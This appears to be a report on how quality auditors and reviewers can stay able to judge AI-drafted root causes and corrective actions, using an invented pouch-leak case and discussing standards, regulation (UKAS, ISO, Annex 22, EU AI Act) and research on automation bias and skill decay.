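# Keeping quality auditors able to judge AI-proposed corrective actions

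## Corrective actions, quality audits and the AI tools that propose fixes

Quality management is the work of making sure that an organisation's products, processes and services meet their requirements. Quality professionals call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. They respond with a standard routine of repairing the damage, looking for the cause, making a change to remove it, and later testing whether the change worked. Internal and external auditors examine how well the organisation follows this routine. In the past few years, companies have added AI tools to it, many of them based on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The tools take a description of a failure and propose a cause and a remedy. A person must still accept, change or reject each proposal, so they need to be able to tell a sound one from a flawed one. That ability may be hard to keep, because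 flawed proposals read much like sound ones and a reviewer may go months without seeing a flaw that matters.

### From a leak to a closed record

The following case is invented. A plant seals medical dressings into film pouches on a single heat-sealing line. Its routine leak test finds about 2 leaking pouches in every 1,000, and the plant's own limit is 3. On 4 March the figure rises to 11 and stays there.

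The plant now has a nonconformity, which *Enhancing Pharmaceutical Product Quality*, a review of the process in drug manufacturing, defines as a failure to meet a specific requirement. The leak test detected this one, but a customer's complaint or an auditor's sample could also have revealed it. The next step is correction, which deals with the nonconformity itself. Here, the plant scraps the leaking pouches. The Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), the British professional body for the field, adds a containment step to limit the spread of the problem until a permanent change is in place. For example, the plant might temporarily test every pouch instead of a sample.

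The plant still needs root-cause analysis to find out why the pouches leak, and investigators have standard aids for this. In the "5 Whys", they keep asking why until they reach something the plant can change. An Ishikawa diagram sorts candidate causes under headings such as people, machines and materials. *Transforming Pharmaceutical Quality with GAMP® AI Guardrails* (Stoop and Walia, 2026) points out that these aids only structure the work, and that people must pick the relevant data, form the hypotheses and decide what caused what.

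Once the investigators have a cause, they choose a corrective action, a change that removes the cause so that the nonconformity does not recur. In everyday speech and some of the industry's own writing, the term also covers scrapping, which deals only with the pouches that have already leaked. Weeks or months later, someone tests whether the corrective action prevented recurrence, which is called an effectiveness check. If the result is good, a quality manager signs and closes the record. Makers of medicines and medical devices call the whole process CAPA, for corrective and preventive action. Other industries run much the same process under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management systems, which requires an organisation to determine the causes of a nonconformity. A new edition came out in September 2026. It keeps the fundamental requirements of the 2015 edition, according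 to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

### Who proposes and who judges

The people who had the problem usually propose the fix, and someone else judges it. Who judges it depends on the audit.

In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself. Under CQI's division of labour, the department that runs the sealing line would work out the cause and the action, and the internal auditor would judge them. But guidance from New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, has the auditor investigate causes in order to set realistic actions, then record the agreed action, a date for it and a follow-up. An internal auditor who follows this guidance can therefore end up judging a fix that he or she helped to write.

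When a supplier has to fix a problem, the customer judges the corrective action. If a hospital group finds the leaking pouches, for example, it sends the plant a supplier corrective action request. The plant answers with an 8D report, an eight-step problem-solving form that Ford formalised in the 1980s. Algoscale's *Automating 8D Corrective Action Reports and Non-Conformance Reports (NCRs)*, a software vendor's guide, gives 24 hours as the usual deadline for the first three steps, so a tool that drafts the report has an obvious use for the supplier.

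In a certification audit, an independent body checks an organisation against a standard such as ISO 9001. NQA, one such certifier, instructs clients in *Managing Non-Conformities* to submit their containment, root cause and actions on a form. NQA's staff judge the submission, and a client who disputes the nonconformity itself can appeal to an independent review.

Regulatory inspections carry heavier consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug makers, and those that fail to meet the agency's manufacturing rules face adverse findings and enforcement, as DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains. The manufacturer proposes the remedy and the agency judges it. The manufacturer remains accountable for its decisions, whatever software it used to make them.

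But someone at the plant approves the file long before an outside auditor opens it. This report uses "reviewer" to mean any auditor or quality professional, inside or outside the plant, who must accept, change or reject an AI proposal.

### Where the AI tools enter

The least contentious use is finding similar past cases. *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?* (Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav, 2024) explored the idea at Merck & Co., the American drug maker known abroad as MSD. *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process* (Salami and Vyas) describes the system the company has since built on that idea. When a user enters a question about a new case, the software searches old reports of deviations, the drug industry's word for departures from the approved process. It searches both by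 keyword and by meaning, and passes the closest matches to a language model, which returns summaries of earlier investigations, patterns of root causes and suggested next steps. Salami and Vyas name over-reliance on AI suggestions as a risk, so they mostly confine generated text to low-risk areas.

Eli Lilly uses similar techniques to look for trends. *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (Coyne, 2026), a slide deck by one of the company's quality advisors, describes software that groups deviations with similar descriptions. A language model names each group, and a human expert decides whether the group is meaningful. Coyne considers it a benefit that every reviewer sees the same groups. This makes reviews more consistent, but a grouping that hides the real pattern will hide it from every reviewer.

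Some tools that retrieve past records also suggest causes. Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) reports that Fujifilm's contract drug-making business has a model that searches roughly two decades of records, proposes root causes and helps investigators decide where to start. People check the evidence and close the case. Mike Tomasco, the company's chief digital and information officer, gave no error rate for the suggestions and no figure for time saved. Outside the drug industry, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-written root-cause reports on failed overnight tests at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. Six practitioners rated the reports for correctness, reasoning and the realism of the proposed fixes. They showed no consistent preference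 between two designs of the system, and the simpler, single-agent design was faster and cheaper. These ratings reflect the practitioners' opinions of the reports, so they don't establish whether the proposed causes were right.

Companies expect AI to save time on drafting. Arora, in *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management*, describes a procedure in which the investigator answers a fixed set of questions and Microsoft's Copilot assistant turns the answers into a formatted report, including corrective actions. Arora says that investigations became significantly shorter but gives no numbers. In PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), Rick Jaenisch of the training organisation Open Biopharma puts the saving at one to four hours per deviation report. He also warns that careless AI drafts can take up more of reviewers' time than they save the writer. When that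 happens, work shifts to the reviewers, whose judgement is supposed to be the safeguard.

Tools also screen drafts written by other people. In Bayern Innovativ's *Artificial intelligence in the automotive industry*, a developer describes AI agents that spot missing entries in customers' and suppliers' 8D reports and ask for clarification. Omnex's *Transform Your Problem-Solving with AI-Powered Insights* advertises a product that drafts 8D reports and also checks finished ones for weak or missing steps. So a supplier can write its answer with one tool and the customer can screen it with another before anyone at either company has thought about the pouches.

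Auditors have also started to use AI in their own work. In a Gartner (2026) poll of 743 internal audit professionals, 60% used generative AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 41% used it to review drafts. The poll covered internal auditors in general and gave no separate figure for quality auditors. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) reports that the FDA uses AI in planning its inspections.

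It is harder to establish how common all this is in corrective-action work. Octave, which sells quality software, commissioned a survey of 2,263 managers and directors at manufacturers in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2026. According to Quality Digest's *Pulse of Quality in Manufacturing 2026 Survey Reveals Surge in AI Adoption* (2026), 47% used AI in quality processes, up from 33% a year earlier. But "quality processes" includes cameras that detect defects and software that fills in documents, and the published results do not separate out corrective actions. A survey by ZenQMS, another quality-software vendor, suggests slower uptake in the life sciences, where about half of quality teams were open to AI but not yet using it, and 80% of respondents had at least one major concern.

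Mayer-Negm (2025), in *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it*, interviewed six senior quality professionals at five drug companies in spring 2025. They used language models for documentation and to spot early signs of trends, but did not think the models were fit to determine a root cause or a corrective action on their own. In June 2026, Wright (2026), in *AI Is Already Inside Your QMS. The Controls Haven't Caught Up*, described commercial quality-management software in which an investigator asks for causes, receives several along with recommended actions, picks one and closes the record. These tools are in use, but it is much less clear whether their suggestions are good. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence for drug companies comes mainly from industry reports, with few peer-reviewed studies.

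### Judging a proposal to retrain the operators

At the invented plant, an investigator enters the leak into such a system. The software finds six earlier leak cases in the archive, five of them closed as operator error. It suggests that operators are setting the sealing temperature inconsistently and drafts a corrective action, which is to retrain every operator on the line and close the record when all of them have signed the training sheet.

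The draft is well written and cites past cases accurately. However, the crew had not changed when the leaks began on 4 March, and the goods-in log shows that the first rolls from a new film supplier went onto the line that day.

An archive full of cases attributed to operator error is realistic. Mayer-Negm's interviewees described root-cause work in their industry as often superficial, with "human error" as a stock explanation. A tool that retrieves past conclusions will repeat that explanation, and the number of matching cases will make it look supported by evidence.

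A competent reviewer first checks whether the proposed cause fits the timing. Inconsistent temperature settings might produce leaks that come and go or cluster on certain shifts, but they do not readily explain a jump on one date with the same crew. The new film would explain the jump, although the matching dates are a strong lead rather than proof, since a mechanic may have replaced a sealing jaw the same morning. The plant can test whether the film is the cause by running leftover rolls of the old film and rolls of the new one on the same day with the same operators.

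The next question is whether the action would remove the cause. Retraining leaves the new film on the line. Trained operators might learn to seal it at a higher temperature, and that might stop the leaks. In that case the corrective action is the new temperature setting, which the plant should test and write into its procedure. If the setting is only something the current operators have learned on the job, the fix will last only until the plant hires someone new.

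The reviewer also asks whether the action could create a new risk. A higher temperature may weaken the film around the seal or damage the dressing inside. Going back to the old supplier may leave the plant short of film. The risks of retraining are less obvious, which is part of its appeal. It would close the case while the unsuitable film kept arriving, and it would add a sixth operator-error case to the archive for the software to find next time.

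The last question is what result would show that the action had worked. Signed training sheets show only that training took place. The plant needs the leak rate back at about 2 in 1,000, and it needs to test enough pouches to know. If 11 in 1,000 still leaked, a sample of 100 pouches would contain no leaks about one time in three (0.989 to the power of 100 is 0.33). With 500 pouches, that chance falls to about 0.4%. But the plant cannot insist on zero leaks in the larger sample, because a line leaking at 2 in 1,000 would produce one on average.

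Software checks on the AI's output might not catch the mistake. Stoop and Walia propose scoring each data source out of 100 before the AI processes any data, with default weights of 0.35 for reliability, 0.30 for relevance, 0.20 for representativeness and 0.15 for abundance. If the data for a deviation score below 60, the investigation is done entirely by hand. They also propose checking, before a person sees the AI's answer, that every factual claim links to an approved source and that no recommendation breaks a regulation. The retraining draft could pass both output checks, since closed investigations count as approved sources and no rule forbids training.

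Stoop and Walia's worked example has the same gap. Inspectors find visible particles in a batch of sterile injections, and the certificates for the stoppers score only 85 for data quality because the supplier is new and has little history. The scheme thus treats the new supplier as a reason to lower the score, whereas an investigator would want to consider it as a possible cause of the particles. Stoop and Walia rate the case 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to a risk number of 60. That number alone would put the case in the second-highest category, but the danger to patients moves it to the highest. In that category, experts must validate every AI hypothesis before the investigation proceeds, so the scheme depends on experts who can still do that.

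### Three failures behind one signature

Suppose the reviewer at the plant approves the retraining. The record now contains a cause, an action and a signature. Wright points out that such a record can look the same whether the professional worked through the evidence or accepted the AI's framing. Bad approvals also differ in ways that call for different remedies.

Perhaps the reviewer read the summary, found it sensible and signed without opening the goods-in log. That would be automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Light checking can be reasonable when a tool with a long good record sorts minor paperwork errors, but leaking medical packaging calls for closer checking. Research on why people come to check too little considers factors such as workload and a run of correct outputs.

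Alternatively, the reviewer may have opened the log, noticed the date of the new film and felt some doubt, but deferred to the software because she reasoned that it had gone through far more cases than she ever would. This is automation bias: following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The second form could occur at the hospital group if its screening tool passed the plant's 8D report as complete and the customer's reviewer took that as a reason to stop reading. Here automation bias overlaps with complacency, and a single lapse can be both.

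The remaining possibility is that the reviewer could no longer tell whether the proposed fix was right. He read the log entry for 4 March but didn't see its significance. Five years earlier, when he investigated leaks himself, he would have checked the film first. This would be skill decay, the loss of an acquired ability through lack of practice. Telling him to be more careful would do little good, because he was already careful. A newcomer who had never learned to investigate would make the same mistake, but would need teaching rather than a refresher.

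Software logs can show whether a reviewer opened the film record, but not whether the reviewer deferred to the AI or no longer understood the record. To find out, someone has to give the reviewer a comparable file without the AI's proposal and see how well he or she judges it. Researchers call this unaided performance, meaning how well a reviewer judges cases when the AI assistance under study is withheld. A reviewer who finds the film change without the AI's proposal, but approves the retraining when the software proposes it, still has the skill and is failing to use it.

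Another approach keeps the AI proposal in the file but plants a known error in it to test whether reviewers find it. The test must also include sound proposals, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw. Rejecting a sound proposal is a false alarm, which wastes time and may block a good fix. The sensitivity index, d′, combines the rates at which a reviewer rejects flawed and sound proposals into one measure of how well they tell the two apart. A reviewer who rejects eight of ten flawed proposals and eight of ten sound ones has a d′ of zero.

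## What standards and regulators ask of human reviewers

Several texts bear on whether reviewers must stay able to judge AI proposals, and they differ greatly in how binding they are. A law binds everyone it covers. The requirements in a standard bind only organisations that have signed up to it, usually because they want a certificate or an accreditation. Guidance binds nobody, although an assessor may ask why an organisation ignored it. A draft can still change. The verbs in a text help show what is binding. ISO (2025), a draft standard on certifying people, explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

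### Guidance for certifiers

Accreditation bodies check the work of certifiers such as NQA. In June 2025 the British accreditation body, UKAS, published a bulletin titled *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It gives guidance on how existing obligations apply to AI and adds no new ones.

A certifier should make sure its staff are competent to use AI systems and can "recognise and evaluate the significance of any unexpected outputs" (clause 2.2.2). It should also monitor the continuing competence and performance of everyone who uses the systems, and be able to show that the monitoring works (clause 2.2.3). Clause 3.1.4 covers the risk that staff rely too heavily on a system's recommendations. A note to that clause suggests audits, training and a "human in the loop", meaning a person oversees the system's output.

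The word "unexpected" is too narrow, because an expected output can also be wrong. The invented plant's archive was full of operator error, so the retraining draft was predictable, and a reviewer who looked hard only at surprising outputs would have passed it. A human in the loop is also an odd remedy for over-reliance, since the human is the one over-relying. Clause 2.2.3 is more useful because it concerns how people perform over time, but UKAS leaves the method to the certifier.

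In 2026 UKAS issued a second bulletin with DAkkS, the German accreditation body. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* is also guidance. It sorts AI use by how far the certifier relies on the system:

- Administrative support has no effect on decisions about conformity. Translating routine emails would count, but translating technical documents that the auditor uses as evidence would not.
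- Advisory use, or decision support, calls for rigorous human competence and for validation of the system. If it affects essential steps of the assessment, the certifier also needs a way to deal with automation bias.
- Delegating the final decision on conformity to an AI system is off limits under current accreditation rules.

Software that reads a client's corrective action and recommends acceptance would be advisory, but whether it stays advisory depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation for a year without looking further, the software has in effect been making the decisions, even though the certifier's paperwork will still describe its role as advice.

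Certifiers have to notify their accreditation body when they adopt AI, and should say how much they rely on it. In *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment*, UKAS promises case studies over the coming year, which may give certifiers a better idea of what adequate oversight looks like.

### Standards for auditors and the people who certify them

ISO 19011 is the international guidance on auditing management systems, written mainly for internal and supplier audits. Its fourth edition came out on 27 May 2026. According to *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026* (2026), a summary by the food-safety certifier FSNS, auditors who use AI tools should understand whether a tool suits the task, its limits and biases, how reliable its output is and how it could affect their conclusions. They remain responsible for evaluating the evidence themselves.

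ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition, and AI is a small part of the revision. The foreword lists remote auditing and virtual locations among the main changes and does not mention AI. Some of the general principles matter more for reviewing AI-proposed corrective actions. Auditors should take on work only if they are competent to do it, and they should be able to make reasoned judgements in every audit situation. The 2018 edition had auditors exercise care in accordance with the importance of the task. The new wording is "irrespective of the importance of the task", which makes it harder to excuse a quick approval because the record looked minor.

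The standard also has a clause on maintaining auditors' competence, which in the 2018 edition called for regular participation in audits and continuing professional development. That made sense when taking part in an audit meant working through the evidence. An auditor who mostly approves AI-drafted findings can take part in forty audits a year and get very little practice at finding causes.

ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for bodies that certify people, who can include auditors. Its March 2026 edition added requirements on AI in clause 6.5, according to the foreword quoted by Certifico. ISO (2026) summarizes them as monitoring and validating AI output, keeping appropriate human oversight, and ensuring competence in the use of AI tools. PJLA's *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* also lists a documented risk assessment. IAS (2026), an accreditation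 body, requires the certification bodies it accredits to follow its transition policy and refers to an internationally agreed period of 36 months.

These requirements concern AI that the certification body uses, for example to write exam questions or watch candidates during a remote exam. They do not establish whether a certified auditor can judge an AI-written corrective action. That ability could be tested when auditors renew their certificates, which the standard requires them to do periodically. The ISO draft defines recertification as confirming a person's continued competence. The organisation that runs an auditor scheme could choose to include cases in the renewal exam that candidates must judge without AI.

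ISO 9001:2026 seems to add little to the 2015 edition. Clause 7.2 of the 2015 edition requires an organisation to determine what competence its people need, ensure that they have it, and keep evidence. When it trains someone to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the training worked. These requirements apply equally to people who review AI proposals and people who run sealing machines. An auditor could therefore ask the dressing plant how it knows that its reviewers are competent, and the plant could probably answer with three-year-old course certificates.

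### Draft rules for medicines

Drug makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and regulators are preparing an annex on AI, *Annex 22*. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the published draft with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates.

Clause 3.3 applies when a model feeds into a human decision and the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model. The manufacturer should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds record-keeping and may also mean reviewing every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

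Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that a manufacturer can test the model less if it controls the reviewer more. In Bhandari's experience, controlling the reviewer is harder, since most teams are used to validating software and much less used to proving that someone's reviews stay consistent. One of Bhandari's clients had a tool that classified deviations by risk and drafted content for CAPA. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. The company noticed that one site never received a "high" only after it compared several months of results. That site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it scored events low when words such as "sterile" were missing. Better reviewers might have caught some of these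 errors one at a time, but the pattern was visible only across many cases.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) proposes testing human reviewers much as drug manufacturers test a sterile filling line. In that demanding test, operators run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and one operator's technique can cause a failure even if the equipment is fine. The test for reviewers would check whether they can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A reviewer would qualify for one version of one system and one use, and a change to any of these would mean reassessing the qualification. The proposal comes from an opinion article, and the draft annex contains no such test.

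Under Clause 4.3, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well people did the job before. Drapeau doubts that many manufacturers know this, since most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. A company that did measure it would also have a baseline of unaided performance, and could measure again two years later to see whether its staff had become worse at finding causes.

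However, clause 3.3 would not apply to most tools that draft corrective actions. The draft covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes large language models and would bar them from critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, qualified staff are responsible for checking the output, and manufacturers "may" consider the annex's principles. The annex would not apply to the invented plant at all, because the plant makes dressings rather than medicines.

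The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page reports signs of support for allowing such models. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views on technical safeguards. It asked what human oversight manufacturers would still need with those safeguards, and whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

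The annex was still a draft after the workshop. Drapeau found no final version on 11 August, and Bhandari described it as a consultation draft on 4 November. Under their work plan, as reported in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors are due to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date. The two dates are compatible because the Commission needs time to publish the text.

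### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act deal directly with the person overseeing an AI system, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is a modest goal, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve the retraining.

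Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a reviewer who sees a flaw may not have the power to hold up a shipment over it.

Neither article applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

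Many quality-management tools will probably stay outside the high-risk category even then. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under listed EU safety laws. Software that drafts a corrective action for a leaking pouch is not a component of the pouch. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. It does not list investigating why a seal leaks. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks within the listed areas.

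But a quality tool can come to fall under the employment category, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the dressing plant's software stopped attributing leaks to "operator error" in general and began ranking operators by how many leaks it attributed to each, the plant might have a high-risk system, even though it bought the software to improve its seals.

### Why the reviewer needs the skill

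Most of these texts set out duties without explaining why. The reasons are fairly easy to infer, and different reasons require somewhat different abilities from reviewers.

The most familiar requirement is accountability. The ISO/IEC 17024 draft makes the certification body responsible for its decisions and forbids it to delegate them. US law makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving specifications and production records. The FDA cited this rule in its April 2026 warning letter to Purolea over AI-generated documents. As Drapeau puts it, a person and a model can share work but not a signature. Such requirements settle who has to answer for a bad approval, but they do less to prevent one, since people can sign for things they cannot judge.

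Error detection therefore needs its own justification, and it is the purpose of UKAS's clause on unexpected outputs and of much of Article 14. The reviewer has to tell flawed proposals from sound ones after seeing the AI's answer. This is easier in some ways than finding the cause from scratch, but harder in others, because the answer the reviewer sees first may be persuasive and wrong.

UKAS places its clause on over-reliance under impartiality, treating it as a form of bias. ISO 19011 helps explain why, because it advises auditors to base their findings only on the audit evidence. If a tool has learned from past records in which operators are blamed, an auditor who defers to it will repeat that bias at every company they audit, even with no stake in the result. Competence lets the auditor form a view independently of the tool.

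Another reason is the need to carry on when a tool fails. UKAS advises certifiers to take a faulty AI system out of service until they have corrected and rechecked it, and to examine how the fault affected earlier work. People must do the job in the meantime, and may have to redo months of old cases. Stoop and Walia's scheme likewise sends an investigation back to people when the data are too poor. This is the most demanding of the reasons, because staff must be able to find causes without a proposal in front of them. A certifier might be able to postpone its decisions for a fortnight, but the dressing plant would have leaking pouches coming off the line.

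### Proving that competence lasts

Almost every text calls for competence in some form, but there is much less guidance on how to show that a reviewer is still competent after two years of using the software.

| Text | Status | Competence it calls for | How to show that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS bulletin, 2025 | Guidance | Recognising unexpected outputs | Monitor staff and demonstrate that the monitoring works; no method given |
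| UKAS and DAkkS bulletin, 2026 | Guidance | Detecting system errors and allowing for automation bias | No method given |
| ISO 19011:2026 | Guidance | Auditing only when competent; understanding the tools | A general clause on maintaining competence |
| ISO/IEC 17024:2026 | Requirement | Using AI tools to certify people | Periodic renewal of certificates; each scheme sets the content |
| ISO 9001:2026 | Requirement | Whatever the job needs | Evidence of competence, with no test specific to AI use |
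| Annex 22 | Draft | Qualified staff and a defined operator role | Monitor performance as in a manual process, if model testing is reduced |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, not yet applicable | Competence, training and authority to oversee high-risk AI | No method given |

The 2025 UKAS bulletin and the draft Annex 22 come closest to addressing whether reviewers stay able to judge AI proposals, since both concern continuing performance. But neither specifies what to measure. A company could track how many reviews each person completes on time, but that figure would improve as reviewers checked less. It could also track how often reviewers reject a proposal, but a falling rate might mean either better software or less attentive reviewers. The texts allow a company to plant errors or sometimes withhold the AI's proposal, but do not require either.

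UKAS and DAkkS make a reasonable case for leaving the method open. They argue that a single set of requirements could not suit every use of AI, and a test for a pharmaceutical investigator would make little sense for a calibration laboratory. Still, regulators in other fields have set specific requirements, such as minimum amounts of recent practice for airline pilots and reactor operators. Certification bodies would apparently welcome more detail. The audience questions on ANAB's webinar page, *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, twice include how to document evidence of human oversight.

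### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that requiring human oversight does much good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

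Green also argues that the policies can do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool, because people assume that someone will catch its mistakes. When nobody does, the blame tends to fall on the person who signed rather than on the vendor or the managers who chose the tool.

This applies to quality work too. Clause 3.3 of the draft Annex 22 links having a human operator to less testing of the model. If the manufacturer then monitors the operator only on paper, it has replaced a test that might have exposed the tool's faults with a signature. At the dressing plant, the reviewer who approved the retraining would probably have to explain herself before the people who bought the software did.

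The best reply draws on Green's own remedy, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before submitting both to public review. Green's argument therefore still allows oversight that has been tested and found to work. A manufacturer also needs people who understand causes and corrective actions to judge whether the tool is good enough to adopt. If it let that skill go because its reviewers were missing errors, it would also lose the ability to assess the software.

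Corrective actions are also easier to check than many of the decisions Green had in mind. An official who denies someone bail on an algorithm's advice never learns what that person would have done if released. The dressing plant can test its two films directly and will later learn from its effectiveness check whether the leaks stopped. A reviewer who must ask for such a test before approving a cause relies less on how convincing the draft seems.

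That seems enough reason to keep human review, but not to rely on it. A company that has never measured how many flawed proposals its reviewers catch has no basis for treating their review as a reason to test the tool less.

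## Theories of how reliance on automation weakens checking

The worry that people lose the ability to supervise machines is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers there automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to a human operator, who was supposed to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement leaves operators least prepared when their job is hardest.

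### Losing the practice

An operator who takes over from an automatic controller needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around its target. After a long spell of only watching the controller, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

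Reviewers of corrective actions depend mainly on cognitive skill. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees will probably not understand or remember much of it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which the next generation of operators would never do. A reviewer at the invented dressing plant who spent ten years investigating leaks may judge AI drafts well for some time, but a successor hired to approve drafts will not have that experience.

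*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's 1983 argument, explains that monitoring needs no less skill than taking over, because unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. Bainbridge also objected that operators are given "an impossible task" when a company installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than they do, then asks them to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

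That objection is weaker for corrective actions. The reviewer has days rather than seconds, and Bainbridge herself noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The reviewer also does not need to retrace the software's calculations, because the goods-in log and a trial of the two films provide separate evidence. But another of Bainbridge's points applies more strongly. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A language model's mistake about a root cause can be hard to notice because the model presents it in fluent prose with accurate citations.

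Bainbridge's main remedy was practice, either running the process by hand for a short part of each shift or using a simulator. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also warned that learning to recognise familiar faults does not prepare people to deal with unknown faults or to choose corrective actions. Following a computer's advice does not prepare them either, because it gives them no practice in thinking. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in.

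This argument about how memory and skill work is supported by a handful of studies and includes no estimate of how fast skill fades. It has still become a standard starting point for work on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and some of its evidence, such as a study of people writing essays with AI, comes from tasks very different from judging a root cause.

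### Attention that goes elsewhere

A reviewer can miss an error without having lost any skill. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and proposed an explanation for both based on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their limited attention. People then shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones.

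Suppose the plant's reviewer has a customer complaint to answer, an audit to prepare for and eleven AI drafts to check. The complaint has no draft answer, so it takes up the morning and the drafts get ten minutes. After a long run of good drafts, ten minutes will feel like enough. Bainbridge observed that operators stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

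On this account, more training in root-cause analysis would not necessarily help. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias among experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it in the studies they reviewed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also summarises their findings on tool design. Bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it does not indicate how confident it is in each case. A tool that drafts a finished corrective action with no confidence rating has both features.

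But competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces. They distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, which resembles complacency, the user never consults easily available evidence that contradicts the system. In the strong form, the user sees that evidence but still defers to the system, which suggests too much trust rather than too little attention.

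Both explanations have some support. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed its bad advice when the contradicting information was easy to reach. Skitka's group thought vigilance and effort mattered far more when the information was harder to get. Putting the goods-in log next to the draft would therefore help a reviewer who would not have looked for it, but would do little for one who sees the date of the new film and still trusts the software.

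Trust can also be too low. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. At the plant, this would lead auditors to raise false alarms about sound corrective actions.

### Deferring to the tool and losing expertise

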